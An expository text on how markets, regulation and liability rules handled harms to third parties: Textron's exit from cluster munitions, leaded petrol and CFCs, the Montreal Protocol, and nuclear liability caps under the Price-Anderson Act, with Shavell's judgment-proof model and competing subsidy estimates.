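Activists next tried to reach arms makers through their shareholders. In 1970 the Council on Economic Priorities, a research group founded by a former stockbroker, published a book profiling the hundred largest companies making antipersonnel weapons, chiefly cluster bombs. Ledbetter regards the book as the beginning of socially responsible investing. Cluster bombs scatter many smaller explosives over a wide area, and those that fail to go off can kill civilians long afterwards. A 2008 treaty bans cluster bombs for the countries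 that join it, but the United States did not.

The American company Textron made the Sensor Fuzed Weapon, which the Cluster Munition Coalition (2016) described as the only cluster munition the United States had exported in recent years. On 30 August 2016 Textron announced that it would stop making the weapon. Its *Form 8-K* (2016), a notice filed with the financial regulator, gave reduced orders as the reason. It added that sales had relied on foreign customers, and that the political environment had made it difficult to obtain the approval these sales needed from both the executive branch and Congress.

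These reasons are hard to separate, because when Washington refused to allow a sale, the manufacturer also lost an order. The Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States* reports that the American government last budgeted for new cluster munitions in 2007, and that manufacturers then made them only for foreign orders. American export law allowed transfers only of weapons with a failure rate below 1%, and only if the buyer kept them out of civilian areas. Human Rights Watch (2016) documented failed Textron weapons in Yemen, where a Saudi-led coalition was using them. In late May the American government suspended transfers to Saudi Arabia. On 16 June the House of Representatives rejected a proposal to write the suspension into law, by 216 votes to 204.

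Campaigners also gave investors some of the credit. In Stop Explosive Investments' *Textron to end the production of cluster munitions*, the director of the Cluster Munition Coalition said that activists had spent many years urging investors to stop financing the company. Textron's notice does not mention this campaign, but that proves little, since companies seldom admit to giving in to critics. The timing, however, suggests a political cause. Years of pressure on investors had not ended production, and Textron withdrew three months after Washington blocked its sales to Saudi Arabia.

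Activists may have mattered more by influencing governments. Their reports from Yemen preceded the suspension, and Human Rights Watch considers the 2008 treaty crucial to Textron's decision. A country that joins the treaty can no longer be a customer, even if its government doesn't care about Textron's reputation. American Electric could replace Dow because the Air Force was still buying, but a competitor replacing Textron would have faced the same lack of orders and the same difficulty getting exports approved.

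The market for cluster bombs could return if governments wanted them again. Textron kept delivering them throughout 2017, according to *Last remaining U.S. producers declare having ended cluster bomb production* by Stop Explosive Investments. According to the Monitor, the American government has taken no steps since 2016 to prohibit production.

### Nuclear weapons and deterrence

Market feedback had even less influence on the first nuclear weapons, because governments built them without any market. Private companies worked on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that produced the first atomic bombs, but the government paid for the work, owned the result and was the only customer. Du Pont built the project's main plutonium plant for its costs plus a one-dollar fee. The project was secret, so the public could not boycott the contractors over it, and investors could not mark down their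 shares. In the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb in 1949, the state owned the factories. Civilian reactors, which came later, did have paying customers and insurers.

A country's arms can also benefit people who did not pay for them, by deterring an attack. NARMIC's *Weapons for Counterinsurgency* (1970), a handbook for opponents of the Vietnam War, describes American policy in the 1950s as based on the belief that the threat of nuclear retaliation would deter a Soviet attack on the United States or its NATO allies. If the threat worked, it protected Europeans who had not paid for the weapons. Such protection is a public good within the alliance, so a country that pays for it alone may buy too little. The rival's loss of security could still outweigh the allies' gain.

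Richardson's equations cannot represent this benefit, because a positive k or l means that more arms on one side always lead to more on the other. The equations would need a negative coefficient to describe a country that gave up competing once its rival pulled far ahead. A rival's response also depends heavily on the type of weapon. France's line of forts along its northern border in the 1930s threatened Germany less than the same money spent on bombers would have.

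It is hard to check how often deterrence works, because a war that did not happen leaves no record of what prevented it. Scholars still disagree over whether arms races make war more likely. People who build weapons have a motive to believe in deterrence. Contakes and Jashinsky (2016), in *Ethical Responsibilities in Military-Related Work*, point out that American chemists defended their work on poison gas in the First World War partly by arguing that it could deter conventional war, a justification that now looks dubious. According to NARMIC, American strategists came to think the nuclear threat was inadequate against guerrilla wars, and the government turned to other weapons for these, including napalm.

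If some arms keep the peace, a tax equal to their external cost would have to become a subsidy for those arms. Neighboring countries would rarely agree on which arms those were.

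## Leaded petrol and CFCs, 1921 to 2021: harm to people who did not buy

Drivers who bought leaded petrol did not mean to hurt anyone, but their exhaust put lead into other people's air, dust and food, including those of children whose parents had no car. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once used in spray cans and refrigerators, did harm even further from the buyer by thinning the ozone layer, which screens out much of the sun's ultraviolet light. Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, helped to invent both products. American shoppers gave up many CFC sprays within a few years of the first warning, but drivers kept buying leaded petrol for half a century, some of them for cars that required unleaded.

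### Why leaded petrol sold

In 1920s engines, part of the fuel often ignited by itself instead of burning smoothly, which made a knocking sound and wasted power. Midgley's team found in 1921 that a little tetraethyl lead stopped the knock. Carmakers could then build engines that got more power from the fuel by compressing it more. *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) describes how General Motors was then trying to overtake Ford's cheap Model T with faster and more stylish cars. Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923, and General Motors helped to create the Ethyl Corporation, which made and marketed the additive from 1924.

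Drivers could not easily tell what they were buying. The pumps carried the name "Ethyl", and a 1927 advertisement in Life magazine promised quicker acceleration and more power on hills without mentioning lead. In 1923 a superintendent at the Bureau of Mines, which was testing the fuel, told a colleague that the bureau also deliberately left "lead" out of its letters, because they might leak to the newspapers and the word would prejudice readers.

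Scientists had warned of the danger before leaded petrol first went on sale. In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. The Surgeon General then asked the chemical company DuPont, which would produce the additive, whether anyone had considered public health. Midgley replied that nobody had done experiments, but that the average street would probably contain too little lead to detect.

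### The deaths of 1924 and the conference of 1925

In late October 1924, five workers died at a Standard Oil laboratory in Elizabeth, New Jersey, where 49 people processed tetraethyl lead. Another 35 suffered tremors, hallucinations and other signs of severe poisoning. One victim's father told reporters that his son would have quit if the plant's doctors had not assured him the work was harmless. At DuPont's plant in Deepwater, New Jersey, the New York Times found that more than 300 cases of lead poisoning had occurred in two years. Workers called the plant the House of the Butterflies because men with lead poisoning hallucinated insects.

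The companies blamed careless workers, but the deaths were sudden and had an obvious cause, and within weeks New York, Philadelphia and many other places had banned leaded petrol. The public was at risk of a slow poisoning that could not be traced to any one driver or company, and the main evidence on that risk came from the Bureau of Mines. General Motors was paying for the Bureau's study, and a contract revised in August 1924 gave Ethyl the right to approve any paper before publication. The day after the fifth man died, the Bureau announced that it had found no danger to the public.

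Ethyl suspended sales in May 1925, and that month the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, held a conference on the fuel in Washington. Frank Howard, speaking for Ethyl, called tetraethyl lead an apparent "gift of God" that would save petroleum. Robert Kehoe, a doctor who advised the company, promised that it would stop selling the fuel at once if anyone showed an actual hazard. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, wanted the company to have to prove the additive harmless before selling it. He predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed.

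Cumming had little power to choose either rule. He told the conference that no federal law let his service control the sale of tetraethyl lead, even if it proved harmful (Nriagu 1998, *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*). He could appoint a committee, and he chose seven respected scientists for it.

The committee had about seven months. It examined 252 men in Ohio, including 77 drivers and 57 garage workers who had used leaded petrol, and compared these two groups with men who had not used it and with workers in dusty lead plants. It studied no children, and the drivers had used the fuel for only about two years. *Report of Committee of Seven Recognized Authorities Appointed by the Surgeon General* (Howell, Chesney and colleagues, 1926) found no good grounds for a ban. But the committee warned that wider use might create a hazard its study could not detect,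 and urged Congress to pay for further research. Sales resumed in 1926, and the government never funded that research.

The authorities failed too. The Bureau of Mines had let a company control what it published, the Surgeon General had no legal power over the fuel, and the government dropped the one recommendation that might have exposed the harm early. The only binding measures, city and state bans, did not last.

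### Four decades of industry research

Kehoe's promise left critics to prove the harm while his employers paid for most of the research. The lead industry built him a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati and paid all but one dollar a year of his salary. By his own account, the laboratory was for a time the only source of new information on safe levels of lead.

Ethyl had little to gain from research that might count against its product. Suppose a thorough study costs 1 million dollars and has a one in three chance of ending a business worth 90 million. The company would spend 1 million to incur an expected loss of 30 million. A study too small to settle the question would be a much better investment, because sales could continue while the answer stayed uncertain. Steamboat owners had neglected research because its benefits went to everyone, whereas Ethyl had a reason to pay for research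 and also to keep others from doing it.

Kehoe argued mainly that lead occurs naturally in the environment, so some lead in the body is normal, and that below a threshold it does no harm. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson attacked both claims. He estimated that the blood of ordinary Americans held at least 100 times the natural amount of lead, and that city air held about 2,000 times the natural amount. The people Kehoe treated as normal had therefore been exposed all their lives. Kehoe maintained that doctors had not seen lead poisoning in small children with less than about 80 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood. By 1985 federal health officials recommended follow-up tests and possible treatment at about a third of that level.

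Nriagu credits Patterson with ending the industry's dominance of the subject. By the early 1970s, more than 270,000 tons of lead a year went into American petrol. Some people outside the industry also still doubted that petrol mattered. According to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, many public health specialists thought flaking lead paint was the main danger to children, and feared that a campaign against petrol would divert money and attention from paint.

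### What removing the lead was worth

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began limiting lead in petrol in 1973, partly to protect health and partly because lead ruins catalytic converters, the devices that clean a car's exhaust. In 1985 it decided to cut the limit from 1.10 grams per gallon of leaded petrol to 0.10 grams by January 1986. *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues, 1985) sets out the agency's analysis. Refiners used lead because it was the cheapest way to raise octane, a measure of how well petrol resists knocking. The cost of the rule was the extra processing needed to reach the same octane with less lead. The table gives the agency's estimates for 1986.

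| | Millions of 1983 dollars | Who gains or pays |
|---|---|---|
| Children's medical care and extra schooling | 600 | Families and taxpayers |
| Adult heart disease and high blood pressure | 5,897 | The public |
| Less smog and other pollution | 222 | The public |
| Car maintenance | 914 | Car owners |
| Fuel economy | 187 | Car owners |
| Extra refining cost | 608 | Refiners, then drivers |

Total benefits were about 13 times the cost. Most of that total depended on two new studies linking lead to blood pressure. The EPA did not rely on these studies because other scientists had not had time to examine them. Without them, the benefits were still about three times the cost.

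The estimated benefit to children was probably too low. The analysts expected the rule to keep 172,000 children below 25 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood in 1986, and valued each case avoided at 3,500 dollars in medical care and remedial teaching, or about 600 million dollars in total. They left out damage that treatment and teaching failed to reverse, and any benefit to children already below that level. Schwartz (1994) argued that the analysis had removed cost as an objection and left only the timing in dispute.

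### What drivers did at the pump

Car owners' savings on maintenance and fuel came to 1,101 million dollars, well above the refining cost. Leaded petrol was therefore a bad bargain for drivers as a group, even before counting any harm to children. Drivers could not see this from the pump price, because unleaded cost less than 2 cents a gallon more to make but sold for about 7 cents more.

A driver who covers 10,000 miles a year at 20 miles per gallon buys 500 gallons. Switching to unleaded would save her about 17 dollars a year in maintenance. If unleaded's higher price reflected only the difference in manufacturing cost, she would pay at most 10 dollars more for fuel and come out ahead. The actual difference in pump price added 35 dollars, so switching would lose her money.

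Schwartz and colleagues offered two explanations for the gap. Service stations may have advertised leaded petrol at a low price to attract passing drivers, or they may have accepted a smaller margin on it because its buyers were more willing to shop around. Either way, competition for price-conscious customers made the more harmful fuel look cheaper than it was.

Some drivers bought leaded petrol even for cars that were supposed to run only on unleaded. EPA surveys found leaded fuel in 13.5% of such vehicles in 1982 and 15.5% in 1983. The true share was probably higher, since owners could refuse to have their cars tested. Lead could ruin a car's catalytic converter. The car would still run, so the owner might not notice, but in newer models emissions of unburnt fuel rose by 500% and carbon monoxide by 300%.

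This is unusually direct evidence about consumer choice. These drivers could tell the pumps apart and could buy unleaded at the same stations, yet at least one in seven chose the fuel that did more harm to other people, to save about 35 dollars a year. The rest may not have been acting out of concern for others, because it was illegal for stations to put leaded fuel in these cars, and many states also forbade drivers to do it. In 1982 the rate was 6.2% in areas that inspected cars' emissions and 15.1% elsewhere, which suggests that the risk of getting caught mattered. Owners of older cars, who could use leaded petrol legally, bought about 85% of leaded petrol in 1983, although some of them worried that unleaded would wear out their engines.

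### Trading the right to use lead

The EPA used a market to remove lead from petrol, once it had limited the total. From 1982, a refinery that used less lead than the limit allowed could sell the unused rights to another refinery. Suppose one refinery can do without a gram of lead for 1 cent, while another would have to spend 4 cents. The first cuts an extra million grams and sells the rights to the second for 2.5 cents a gram. Each ends up 15,000 dollars better off, and the total amount of lead is the same as if they had not traded. In the second quarter of 1984, about 73% of refiners took part, trading the rights to about 14% of the lead.

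In 1985 the EPA also let refineries bank lead rights for later use. A refinery that made 5 million gallons with 0.90 grams of lead per gallon, when the limit was 1.10, could bank 1 million grams. In 1986 it could then make 10 million gallons at 0.20 grams per gallon, twice the new limit. The analysts expected banking to save the industry about $200 million over three years. A refinery that understated its lead use could have sold rights it had not earned, so the GAO, Congress's auditor, examined how well the EPA checked the reports.

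Schwartz and colleagues also considered a Pigouvian tax on each gram of lead. They thought the right tax would be high enough to push nearly all leaded petrol down to 0.10 grams, much the same result as under the limit. The EPA might also have needed a new law to impose the tax, and the delay would have cost more than the tax could save.

### The last pump and the lost IQ points

Other countries took much longer. According to the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), 117 countries still used leaded petrol in 2002. UNEP then ran a campaign to end its use. Algeria was the last country to stop, in July 2021, 98 years after the first sale. DW's *Last country halts the sale of leaded petrol* (2021) reports UNEP's estimate that the worldwide phase-out prevents 1.2 million premature deaths a year.

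McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated how many IQ points Americans alive in 2015 had lost because of childhood lead exposure. They combined census figures with surveys of lead in children's blood, and used records of leaded petrol use going back to 1940 to estimate exposure before national blood surveys began. They then calculated each age group's loss from its exposure and added up the losses.

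The total loss was about 824 million IQ points, or 2.6 points per person on average. As children, more than 170 million people had blood lead above 5 micrograms per decilitre, the level that health officials treated as harmful in 2015. The total is less certain than it looks because it depends on reconstructed exposure and an assumed link between blood lead and IQ. Blood tests also pick up lead from paint, food and other sources. EPA analysts attributed about half of the lead in Americans' blood in the 1970s to petrol.

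Nobody could have collected damages for a loss of this kind, because a child who scored 97 instead of 100 could not have known about the loss, let alone shown whose exhaust caused it.

### The aerosol boycott

CFCs looked much safer than tetraethyl lead. They do not burn, they are not poisonous in ordinary use, and they hardly react with anything. In *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes* (1974), the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that this stability was itself the danger. CFCs last long enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom (Cl) then destroys ozone (O₃) in two steps:

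Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The reaction leaves the chlorine atom unchanged, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and causes more skin cancer. Someone who sprayed a can of deodorant bore almost none of this harm, and much of it would come decades later.

In 1974 this was a prediction from chemistry, and nobody had yet measured a loss of ozone, but American shoppers still responded. Newspapers and television covered the theory widely, and campaigners called for a boycott. In 1975 the household products company S. C. Johnson announced that it would stop using CFCs and advertised this on its cans. Sales of CFC aerosols are generally thought to have fallen by more than half before a federal ban on most of them took effect in 1978.

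Shoppers gave up very little by joining the boycott. Roll-on deodorants and pump sprays worked about as well, and hydrocarbon propellants such as butane were flammable but cheaper than CFCs. Some of the fall may also have been due to the recession of the mid-1970s, or to manufacturers who expected a ban and changed their products early. But S. C. Johnson evidently thought that customers cared, and its promise gave competing brands a reason to follow. As in the heater market at its best, a seller advertised a safer product, though here the added safety was for people other than the buyer.

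Consumers did not always boycott CFC sprays when a cheap substitute existed. British aerosol makers had access to the same substitutes, but most gave up CFCs only in the late 1980s, after scientists had found a hole in the ozone layer and Friends of the Earth had campaigned against the sprays.

### The uses that shoppers could not see

Aerosols had accounted for roughly half of the CFCs used in the United States. The rest went into refrigerators, car air conditioners, foam and solvents for cleaning electronic circuits. These other uses kept growing, and by the mid-1980s they had offset most of the worldwide fall in aerosol use. Computer buyers could not see that the manufacturer had washed the circuit boards in a CFC. People buying a refrigerator might have known about the gas inside, but no shop sold an equally good model without it.

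| Product | Could the buyer tell? | Cost of avoiding it | What buyers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC spray cans, 1974–1978 | Yes, once brands advertised it | Little or nothing | Many switched before the ban |
| Leaded petrol in cars built for unleaded, 1983 | Yes, at the pump | About 7 cents a gallon | At least 15.5% of cars ran on leaded |
| CFCs in refrigerators, foam and electronics | Rarely | High, or no substitute | Use kept growing |

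Buyers acted to protect others where they could see the product and replace it cheaply. The aerosol boycott also had a clear target, whereas each driver who bought leaded petrol was one of millions adding to pollution that was already all around them. Three cases are too few to separate the effects of visibility and price from those of publicity or the law, though later experiments on ethical buying could vary price and information directly.

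### DuPont changes its position

DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, made much the same promise that Kehoe had made for Ethyl. In 1975 it advertised that it would stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs endangered health by depleting ozone. It looked for substitutes, but cut that work back around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely. The substitutes were technically possible but would have cost several times as much as CFCs, and customers had no reason to pay more for a gas that cooled no better.

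In September 1986 DuPont backed international limits on CFCs. British scientists had reported the ozone hole over Antarctica the year before, though its cause was still in dispute. A lawsuit was also pressing the EPA to regulate CFCs further. A treaty would bind DuPont's European competitors too, while rules for the United States alone would have hurt DuPont and left those competitors free to keep selling.

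Limits would also create a market for substitutes. Suppose a CFC sells for 1 dollar a kilogram and earns its maker 10 cents, while a new gas sells for 4 dollars and earns 80 cents. Without a limit, nobody buys the new gas, and the company that developed it loses its investment. If every customer has to give up the CFC, a company with a head start in research can earn more than before. DuPont said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if the market justified the investment, which in practice required governments to restrict CFCs.

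Profit does not fully explain the timing of DuPont's decision to stop making CFCs. Three senators had reminded DuPont's chairman of the company's 1975 promise, and on 4 March 1988 he replied that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. On 15 March a panel organised by NASA reported that ozone had also declined over the populated northern hemisphere. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs altogether. It eventually acted on evidence, which Ethyl had promised to do but never did. One difference was that NASA and other public bodies had produced much of the evidence on CFCs, and another was that DuPont expected to have something else to sell.

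### The Montreal Protocol

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, between DuPont's two announcements. The treaty required industrial countries to freeze their use of the main CFCs and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 its members agreed to phase out these CFCs and set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change.

The ozone layer is a public good, so a country could have hoped to stay outside the treaty, enjoy the protection and sell cheap CFCs to everyone else. The treaty's trade measures made this unprofitable. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members, and later had to stop exporting CFCs to them and stop importing their products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. Suppose a non-member exported 600,000 of these refrigerators a year. It would lose 60,000 sales if members bought a tenth of its exports, and 540,000 if they bought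 nine tenths. Each new member therefore gave the remaining countries more reason to join.

The United States also had strong reasons to act alone, because the EPA expected the American lives saved from skin cancer to be worth far more than the cost of replacing CFCs, even if other countries did nothing. In Olson's terms, the country came close to being a privileged group on its own. No buyer of a spray can and no manufacturer was ever in that position.

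Every member of the United Nations has since joined the treaty. Compliance has been easier to check than with arms control treaties, because few companies made CFCs and the gases show up in air samples around the world. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and other researchers soon traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers.

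## Nuclear power since 1957: liability caps and accidents too large to pay for

Leaded petrol and CFCs did their harm gradually, through millions of small purchases, whereas a nuclear power station can run for decades and hurt almost nobody, then ruin a region in a day. In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated American nuclear power, published WASH-740, an estimate of the damage a major accident could do. In its worst case, a meltdown near a large city would kill 3,400 people, seriously injure 43,000 and destroy $7 billion of property. Private insurers were willing to cover $60 million, less than 1% of the property damage.

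Fear of such an accident and its costs kept companies from building nuclear plants, according to EBSCO's *Price-Anderson Act Limits Nuclear Liability*. In one sense market feedback worked well here, because insurers and investors reacted to a harm before it happened. But Congress wanted the reactors, and in September 1957 it passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limited total liability for an accident to $560 million. Insurers would pay the first $60 million and the federal government the other $500 million, according to Multinational Monitor (1986), a campaigning magazine. After the worst accident in WASH-740, victims would have recovered at most 8 cents for each dollar of lost property, and only if nothing was paid for deaths and injuries.

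### Who pays under the Act

Congress meant the Act to protect an infant industry for about ten years, but has renewed it repeatedly. The most recent renewal, in 2024, extended the power to cover new reactors until the end of 2065.

The government's share of the coverage shrank over time. In the mid-1970s, private insurance covered $125 million of the $560 million and the government covered the other $435 million, according to a White House memo in the Ford Library. Congress later replaced the government's share with payments from the owners of other reactors, and in 1988 it raised the liability limit to about $7 billion.

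The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes the present arrangement. Each site carries $500 million of private insurance. If the damage is greater, the owner of every large reactor in the country must contribute up to $158 million per reactor, whichever reactor failed. With 95 reactors in the scheme, that comes to $15.0 billion, or $15.5 billion with the insurance, and a 5% surcharge can raise the total to about $16.3 billion. Owners would pay no more than $24.7 million per reactor a year, so victims might wait more than six years for all the money. Above the limit the companies owe nothing, and Congress would decide whether to pay more. Some writers have proposed similar layers of cover for AI developers.

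Reactors under 100 megawatts are too small to join the scheme and still have something close to the 1957 arrangement. Their owners buy at most $74 million of insurance, and the government pays for any further damage up to $560 million.

Supporters of the Act argue that it pays victims quickly, and the Three Mile Island accident supports their claim. In March 1979 a reactor in Pennsylvania partly melted, though little radiation escaped. Insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left the area. They paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. That was about half of the $140 million of private cover then available, and no American accident since has exceeded the first layer.

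The same scheme does much less to deter carelessness. If a reactor in Ohio causes $15.5 billion of damage, its owner contributes $158 million for that reactor, and the owner of a reactor in Arizona that had no part in the accident contributes the same. The careless owner will lose the plant and may pay more for insurance afterwards, but about 99% of the second layer comes from the other reactors.

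### How much risk a firm accepts when it cannot pay

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how a firm behaves when it could do more harm than it can pay for. His example was an electricity company with $100 million in assets that is considering a reactor that could cause billions of dollars in losses.

Call the harm h, the most the firm can lose w, and its yearly spending on safety x. The chance of an accident in a year, p(x), falls as spending rises. The firm chooses x to make this total as small as possible:

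x + p(x) · min(h, w)

Here min(h, w) means whichever of the two is smaller. To get a definite answer, suppose that safety spending has diminishing returns of a simple kind:

p(x) = p₀ · e^(−x/k)

In this formula p₀ is the risk if the firm spends nothing, and k measures how expensive safety is. Each extra 0.69k of spending halves the risk. An extra dollar of spending therefore lowers the chance of an accident by p(x)/k and saves the firm p(x) · min(h, w)/k in expected losses. The firm keeps spending until the last dollar saves exactly one dollar, which happens when

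p(x) = k / min(h, w)

The risk the firm accepts is thus inversely proportional to the loss it counts. A firm that counts $560 million of a $7 billion harm accepts 12.5 times the risk it would accept if it counted the full harm. This ratio understates the effect of the original Act, because the government had agreed to pay $500 million of the $560 million. If the firm and its insurer counted only their own $60 million, the ratio would be 117.

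The table uses a k of $1 million and a risk of one in ten a year without any safety spending. The risks in the table are far too high for a real reactor, but the ratios between the rows would be the same for any k, as long as the firm spends something on safety.

| Loss the firm counts | Safety spending a year | Chance of an accident a year | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7 billion (all of it) | $6.6 million | 1 in 7,000 | $1 million |
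| $560 million | $4.0 million | 1 in 560 | $12.5 million |
| $60 million | $1.8 million | 1 in 60 | $117 million |

Counting only $560 million saves the firm about $2.5 million a year on safety and adds $11.5 million a year to the expected harm to others.

The result assumes that the firm knows its risk, cares only about average losses, has to pay whenever it causes harm and has nothing else to lose. It also assumes that an accident always does the same amount of damage and that no regulator sets a minimum. Shavell treated care as effort that does not use up the firm's assets, and *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn 2002) examines how the result depends on this. If care costs money, a firm that spends on safety has less left for a court to take. That hardly matters here, because the firm spends a few million dollars to avoid losing hundreds of millions.

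The rule of liability matters more. Under a negligence rule, a firm that takes proper care owes nothing even if an accident happens, so it gains more from being careful. In the example, proper care costs $6.6 million a year. A firm with $560 million at stake would still take less than proper care, because it would spend $4.0 million on safety and expect to pay $1 million in damages, a total of only $5 million. But any firm with more than about $2.6 billion at stake would take proper care, even though $2.6 billion would cover little more than a third of the harm.

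### Insurance, regulation and what the operator loses anyway

If the firm cannot pay for the whole harm, the law could make it buy insurance that would. Shavell imagined a company worth $200 million that must carry a $1 billion policy. If the insurer can check how safely the plant runs and set the premium accordingly, the company has the right incentives when it decides whether to build the plant and how to run it. If the insurer can't see how well the company trains its operators, the policy makes things worse, because the company no longer risks even its own $200 million. Shavell (2005) reached the same conclusion in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. The Hartford company could inspect boilers well enough to make this work, but no one ever asked it to insure a harm of $7 billion.

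The other remedy is a regulator who orders safety measures directly. Shavell's 1984 comparison of lawsuits and rules lists four considerations, two of which clearly favour rules for reactors. No operator could pay for the worst accident, and many victims could never sue successfully, because a cancer that appears 20 years later looks like any other cancer. The cost of running the system also favours rules, since an agency has fewer than a hundred large reactors to watch. Knowledge is more evenly divided, because operators know their own plants best but a regulator can study near-accidents at all of them.

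Regulation also leaves a gap, as Shavell pointed out in 1986, because a company that obeys every rule still does not pay for the risk that remains. It may therefore build reactors that would not be worth building at their full cost. Regulation also depends on the regulator's knowledge and persistence. In a lawsuit over Canada's liability cap, an economist testified that a memo showed Ontario Hydro, the country's main nuclear operator, using its discretion over safety to look for cheaper alternatives. In August 1997 the company took seven reactors out of service after a report called safety at its plants only "minimally acceptable".

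The simple model leaves out how much operators can lose even with a liability cap. After a near-accident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, the regulator fined the owner about $6 million, but the owner reportedly spent hundreds of millions on repairs and replacement electricity, according to Horst (2006), in *The Economics of Nuclear Power*. The plants most likely to have accidents also tend to break down most often, so an owner who wants to sell electricity has a reason to maintain them. This feedback comes through the owner's own property, much as it did for steamboat owners who feared losing their boats. If the plant is worth $3 billion, then w in the model is at least $3 billion, and for a $7 billion harm the firm accepts 2.3 times the proper risk instead of 12.5 times. For a $100 billion harm, it would still accept 33 times the proper risk.

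### Estimates of the subsidy

A cap on liability is a subsidy in the sense that it saves the company money on insurance. Economists' estimates of the saving differ by a factor of thousands.

Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, started from two figures. Operators paid about $400,000 a year for the first $160 million of cover, and the regulator put the chance of a worst-case accident, causing $10 billion of damage, at 8 in 10 million per reactor each year. Dubin and Rothwell fitted a curve to these figures to estimate the chance of accidents of every size in between, then added up the expected damage above the cap.

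Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, found that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance policy. The insurers paid for the first $160 million of damage from any accident, however large, but Dubin and Rothwell had treated the policy as covering only accidents that did less than $160 million of damage. They therefore attributed the whole premium to these smaller accidents, which made accidents in general look too likely. Correcting this cut the subsidy estimates by a factor of four to ten. Horst later found that both teams had left a term out of their formula, and his correction nearly eliminated the estimated subsidy.

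| Estimate | Subsidy per reactor a year, $560 million limit | Subsidy per reactor a year, 1988 limit |
|---|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell | $60 million | $22 million |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes | $13.3 million | $2.3 million |
| Horst, same method corrected | $33,000 | $3,000 |
| Horst, revised model with a $500 billion worst case | $5.1 million | $3.2 million |

A rough check suggests that the first figure was far too high. If no accident can do more than $10 billion of damage, an expected loss of $60 million a year requires at least one such accident about every 170 years at each reactor. By then, American reactors had run for well over 1,000 years in total without one. But Horst's lowest figures are no more reliable. His corrected version of the method implies that each reactor has a 6.8% chance per year of an accident that does significant damage outside the plant, which is implausibly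 high. His result under the 1988 limit also rises more than a thousandfold when he revises the model and assumes a larger disaster.

The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis* (2008) put the subsidy at about $600,000 a year, less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new reactor. But its stated figures, a $500 billion accident that happens three times in 100 million years, give an expected cost of only $15,000 a year. The accident would have to be 40 times as likely to reach $600,000.

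These estimates rest on guesses about events that have almost never happened. Writing in Regulation (2002), Heyes cautioned that neither his own estimate nor the one he had corrected was precise. The method assumes that the insurer knows the true risk and has set the premium to match, but he argued that nobody knows it, a situation he called "symmetric ignorance". His own guess ranged from 0.5 to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. For a large reactor, the upper end would be more than $2 billion a year. This uncertainty makes it hard to set either a Pigouvian tax or a private insurance premium for a disaster without precedent.

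Some economists doubt that the cap is a subsidy. *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, quotes Rothwell's later conclusion that the Act had provided no direct subsidy. Without the Act, a company facing an enormous claim would go bankrupt, and its victims might collect less than they would from the shared fund. Horst also regards bankruptcy as the right comparison. The objection is sound for compensation, but bankruptcy also caps liability, so abolishing the Act would leave the company with much the same incentive to take too much risk.

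Charging nuclear companies the full cost of their accidents could even do harm if other power stations pay nothing for the harm they cause. In most of the scenarios in Heyes and Liston-Heyes's *Capping Environmental Liability*, accidents at a Canadian reactor cost outsiders less than 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. A study of the same company's other plants put the cost of pollution from coal at 3.5 cents. If more expensive nuclear power had led Ontario to burn more coal, more people might have been hurt.

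### Fukushima, where liability had no limit

Japan never capped its nuclear operators' liability. A 1961 law made them strictly liable for all nuclear damage, although it required financial cover of only 120 billion yen per site, about $1.5 billion in 2011. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi station, and three reactors melted down. The station's owner, Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), was one of the largest electricity companies in the world, and its shares had been worth about $40 billion the day before the tsunami.

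Damages to the public have since passed $90 billion, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the total cost, including decontamination and dismantling the reactors, at about 21.5 trillion yen (roughly $190 billion). Earth Track, a group that monitors energy subsidies, calculates that the liabilities were more than 15 times the American pool's maximum payout.

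TEPCO could not pay the compensation it owed, so in 2011 the government set up a fund to provide the money and recover it over decades from TEPCO and the other nuclear companies. In 2012 the state took majority control of TEPCO. Shareholders lost most of their investment, but the rescue protected the banks and bondholders who had lent to the company. Lenders who expect a rescue have little reason to check a borrower's safety measures, such as the height of its sea wall.

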